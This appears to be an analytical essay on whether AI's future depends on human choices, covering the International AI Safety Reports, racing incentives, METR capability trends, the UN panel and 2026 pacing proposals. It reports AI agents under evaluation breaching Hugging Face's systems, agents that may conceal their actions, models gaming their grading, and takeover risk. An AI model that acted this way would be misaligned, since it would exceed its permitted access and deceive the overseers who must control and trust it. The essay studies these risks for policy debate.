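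Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, that competition between companies or countries "can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead", and that competitive pressures "may partly determine" the risk of loss of control. In the key findings, they also describe the decisions of societies and governments as determining AI's future. The two statements are compatible only if governments can influence that competition.

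Pressure to develop AI was evident in early 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bengio called AI agents "the most dangerous path". Silicon UK reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed on the same panel that companies should reduce the risks of agents but said they were under pressure to build them. France announced $112 billion of AI investment around the time of the Paris summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the summit that "the AI race is far from over", according to Campos and Touzet's commentary for RUSI.

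An enforceable agreement works by making racing less valuable. Suppose both countries accept a penalty of 2 for racing, such as losing trade or access to chips. Racing against a careful rival now gives 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from taking care. Racing against another racer gives 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from taking care. Care is then the better choice whatever the other country does, and any penalty above 1 has the same effect.

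The penalty also has to be likely. If inspectors catch only 40% of violations, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per violation, which is less than the gain from racing. If they catch 60%, it averages 1.2, which is more than the gain. The report admits that there is no reliable way to check compliance. This is a serious gap in the case that AI's future depends on human choices, because governments could reach an agreement and still have reason to break it.

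Evidence about the dangers can change the numbers too. If both governments came to believe that racing together would be a disaster, worth 0 to each instead of 2, a country facing a racing rival would do better to hold back and get 1. That assumes one country's restraint would be enough to avert the disaster. Each would still be tempted to race against a careful rival, but racing would no longer be the better choice in every case. A scientific report can help here without recommending any policy, if governments believe it.

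Agreement looked distant in Paris, where Fu Ying said that worsening relations between America and China were harming efforts to manage the risks together. Transformer called this a collective action problem that only international agreements could solve. Campos and Touzet pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference on the civilian use of nuclear energy, where technical exchange led to a lasting forum for talks during the Cold War. RUSI's later commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, recommended focusing more narrowly on security risks. These points suggest that rivals can sometimes bargain, but none of them shows that an AI agreement would come in time.

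### Who does the choosing

Agreements between governments would still leave the building of AI to companies. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that a small number of companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI. Computer Weekly reported that this concentration lets "a small handful of powerful companies" dominate decisions about how AI develops and how people use it. Most people in the "societies" that the report's key finding refers to have no part in those decisions. Knott adds that market concentration creates economic inequality within countries as well as between them.

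Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and another of the report's senior advisers, had made a related argument about technology in general before the report came out. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that technology has no preset direction and tends to follow the interests and vision of whoever has power. They think businesses have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more useful, and that unions, regulation and taxes could change this. They therefore agree that choices shape technology, and they reject the kind of determinism that Mechanize defends. But their argument makes the phrase "choices made by people" sound too reassuring, because the people who choose are often not the ones who live with the results.

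Governments write the laws that companies must follow, so a government that leaves the decisions to companies has made a decision too. How much that decision matters varies greatly from country to country. Developers in the United States produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023, according to a passage of the report that Computer Weekly quoted. The American government can regulate those developers directly, so its absence from the Paris statement arguably mattered more than most of the 58 national signatures.

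Governments also compete to attract the companies they might regulate. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings at the summit, leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. The executives had an interest in giving that impression, but President Macron was publicly advertising France's nuclear power to AI firms with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". A country bidding for a data centre is in a poor position to impose conditions on the centre's owner. The report's sentence would be more exact if it named the few companies that build the most capable systems and the few governments able to constrain them.

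### "AI as Normal Technology"

Two other contributors to the report, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, accept that people can steer AI but expect a much narrower range of futures. Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Kapoor sat in the same writing group as Besiroglu. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but still count as "normal" in their sense. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it.

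Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle of the report's range is likely and both ends are unlikely. They expect large effects to arrive over decades, because companies and public bodies take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology, even when the technology improves quickly. Fast adoption would therefore count against their view more than fast progress in capabilities would. The 2025 report has some evidence against them, since individuals were taking up general-purpose AI very rapidly compared with earlier technologies, although the pace among businesses varied widely by sector. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of those individuals used it for only a small part of their working time.

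They give policy a large role, but mostly a different one from what people worried about loss of control have in mind. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. They think keeping AI under human control doesn't require drastic intervention. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

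They disagree with the more worried contributors far more about whether AI's future is uncertain than about whether it depends on human choices, and this affects which choices look sensible. If AI is a normal technology, strict limits on who may build it would do much damage for little gain. But resilience may be too weak a defence if loss of control is a real possibility, because a society can recover only from harms that leave it able to act.

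## The 2026 report and the decisions taken that year

The second edition of the report, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), makes a weaker claim about human choices than the first. Its conclusion states that AI's trajectory is "not fixed: it will be shaped by choices made over the coming years", whereas in the 2025 edition choices "determine" AI's future. "Shape" is easier to defend because it leaves room for other influences, such as luck in research.

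The 2025 key finding named societies and governments as the ones who decide. The 2026 conclusion names developers, governments, institutions and communities, and the introduction also mentions individuals. Both 2026 passages list developers first, which seems right since a few companies build the most capable systems. Neither passage indicates how much influence each group has.

The uncertainty claim changed more. The 2026 report's conclusion calls the trajectory "deeply uncertain", but the range it describes is now from a plateau in progress to dramatic acceleration, rather than from very positive to very negative outcomes. It states separately that the social impact of any given level of capability depends on how people deploy and use AI and how others respond. This is an improvement, because the earlier editions largely treated the speed of progress and its outcome as one question.

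Events in 2025 also provided some new evidence that decisions matter. Several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions began turning such practices into law. These cases show that companies can change their behaviour, but not how much harm the changes prevent. Bengio and colleagues still find that safeguards have significant limitations.

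### Who backed the 2026 edition

The American government does not appear to have backed this edition. The report lists 29 countries that nominated experts to its Expert Advisory Panel, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The list includes China but not the United States, and the report gives no reason. Many of its writers and advisers still work at American universities.

Nominating an expert is a limited form of backing. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report still carries its disclaimer about governments' views. Britain and India showed slightly more support, as a minister from each wrote a foreword. India was about to host the next AI summit, and its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety in the Global South to fair access to computing power and data.

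### The scenarios for 2030

The report includes scenarios developed with the OECD to make the uncertainty more concrete. The executive summary describes three scenarios, in which progress slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates. The full chapter splits the first scenario in two.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
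| Progress slows | They are useful assistants that can operate a computer but can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
| Progress continues | They are expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work towards broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

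The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open whether people end up better or worse off. Their causes are mostly technical and economic: limits to training methods, shortages of energy or data, falling investment, new algorithms, and AI's own contribution to AI research. No government decides to slow AI down in any of them. The scenarios therefore support the claim that AI's future is uncertain much more than the claim that it depends on human choices.

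The report also uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Experts in its study gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. They also expected few autonomous vehicles on the roads in 2030 because of public resistance, infrastructure and regulation. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. "Superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave an 8% chance. The interim report had given no probabilities of this kind.

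Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. They chose emerging risks because scientists understand them least, so it isn't surprising that the report finds deep uncertainty. The narrower scope also removes some of the easier support for the claim that AI's future depends on human choices, because governments have long experience regulating privacy and copyright and almost none preventing loss of control.

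### How fast AI progressed in 2026

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 2026 report gave a length of half an hour and a doubling time of seven months.

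The two lengths are not comparable, because AI agents succeed 80% of the time on the half-hour tasks and only 50% of the time on the 27-hour ones. Task length depends heavily on the success rate used. Around the beginning of 2026, when agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour, the longest tasks that any agent completed 50% of the time were about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

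Doubling times are easier to compare. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers fit a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the length at which the chance is 50%, and k the steepness of the curve, then

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/k). If k stays constant, the 80% length is a fixed fraction of the 50% length, so both double at the same rate. A k of 0.6 makes the fraction about a tenth, which matches the figures from early 2026. If k is still 0.6, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to slightly under three hours at 80%. That is more than five times the report's half hour, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given about three times.

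For software tasks, the pace of 2026 best fits the "progress accelerates" scenario. In the "progress continues" scenario, AI completes month-long tasks in 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, or 8.4 doublings from half an hour. Starting in December 2025, those doublings would take until late 2030 at seven months each, which matches that scenario, but only until the middle of 2028 at 3.6 months each.

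The speed of growth in time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so progress across that range looks more impressive than it is. The recent growth began from about an hour, so this doesn't explain it away.

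The bigger doubt is whether software tests represent other work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newer models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

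Performance inside companies is weaker too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at 80% success, task lengths projected from METR's data were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times those Google measured. Naam also finds that internal performance is growing more slowly than METR's trend and that the gap is widening. If the two were growing at the same rate, a factor of 33, or about five doublings, would be a lag of only 18 months.

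The "accelerates" scenario also expects AI to contribute substantially to its own development, and there is some evidence of that. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI's help with research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. AI in late 2026 was thus advancing at the pace of the report's fastest scenario, but hadn't shown the breadth of ability that the scenario describes for 2030.

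The future is still hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 50% length of 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure, measured on a harder set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

Fast progress also doesn't settle whether outcomes will be good. METR's measure counts useful and harmful tasks in the same way. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that writes working software can also help to write malware, but they could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The evidence from 2026 reduces uncertainty about the speed of progress much more than uncertainty about outcomes, although faster progress leaves governments less time to respond.

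### The claim at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel. Its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers benefits, human rights and the economy as well as safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

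The panel also restated the evidence dilemma, but its summary mentions only the danger of waiting too long for clear evidence, not the harm of acting too early. This brings the panel closer to the precautionary principle, which Bengio's team had dropped in 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI next published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. According to Bengio, loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and all three were present together in a real system.

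This does not necessarily reverse the February report's finding that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, because the two groups define the term differently. The February report's definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control, while the UN panel's much broader definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

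The brief has mixed implications for the claim that AI's future depends on human choices. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which better decisions could fix. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Today's safeguards might then fail against agents that understand them. If so, governments could make every sensible decision now available and still not be safe unless researchers find better methods.

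Bengio made the strongest version of the choice claim two days later. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices". The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio answered, "They can." This reply to the competition objection is direct but incomplete, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to competitors. Bengio seemed to recognise this, adding that nobody should count on the companies to slow down.

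Bengio therefore called for licensing, compulsory liability insurance, proof of safety before training and deployment, and international agreements. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, is not allowed to recommend any of these. The speech shows which choices he thinks are right, not what the report's contributors found.

### Proposals and commitments in 2026

Many people in the industry also wanted to slow down, or at least to have the means to. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter, which was non-binding, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

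In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and in November he set out possible legislation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. This is nearly the report's choice claim, and it again lists developers first. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the right choices could make the risks "very small", a much more confident view than the report's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

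The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let governments block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's rate of doubling, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by roughly half to three quarters during that wait, so the delay would be noticeable but short. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

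David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The worry is reasonable for testing and paperwork but less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly restrain whichever company had the strongest models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had backed the September call.

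Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the opposite side, as a supporter of regulation. Karpf agreed that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", nearly the interim report's words, but did not want the industry to police itself. Karpf observed that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Both Amodei and Karpf think people can choose AI's future, but they disagree about who should choose it.

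On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic has also taken steps on its own. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company was already applying a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit.

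| Step | Kind of decision | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Request to the US government | Binds nobody |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposal to lawmakers | Not law |
| Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Voluntary commitment | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary commitment | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary commitment | Work has begun |
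| Anthropic's 14-day limit | Company rule | In force |

The last two steps show that a company's decisions can change how it develops AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a training delay at Anthropic that shows the same thing. These decisions count against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But no one has yet measured whether any of these steps has made a bad outcome less likely. Voluntary commitments also lack the kind of penalty that would make care the better choice for a company whose rivals are racing.

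### Takeover within three years, or slower change

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the 2026 report, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

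Three other contributors to the 2026 report, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, took a different view that month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

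The 2026 report has evidence for the slower view. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Such delays give society time to adapt to effects that depend on adoption. They offer much less protection against a takeover, which could begin with agents that a developer runs internally before anyone has bought the product, much as the Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation.

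The gap between models' coding and their judgement matters more to this dispute, because a takeover would presumably demand judgement and planning in unfamiliar situations, where METR still finds models weak. If those abilities catch up with coding over the next year or two, Christiano's timetable will look more plausible; otherwise, Kapoor and colleagues will have the better case. Both views are compatible with the claim that AI's future depends on human choices, but a three-year timetable would leave little time for the institutional reform that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

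They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that known spending on resilience was small relative to investment in AI, even after the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include it. The British government's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million to protect societal systems. By comparison, $500 billion over four years has been pledged to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.
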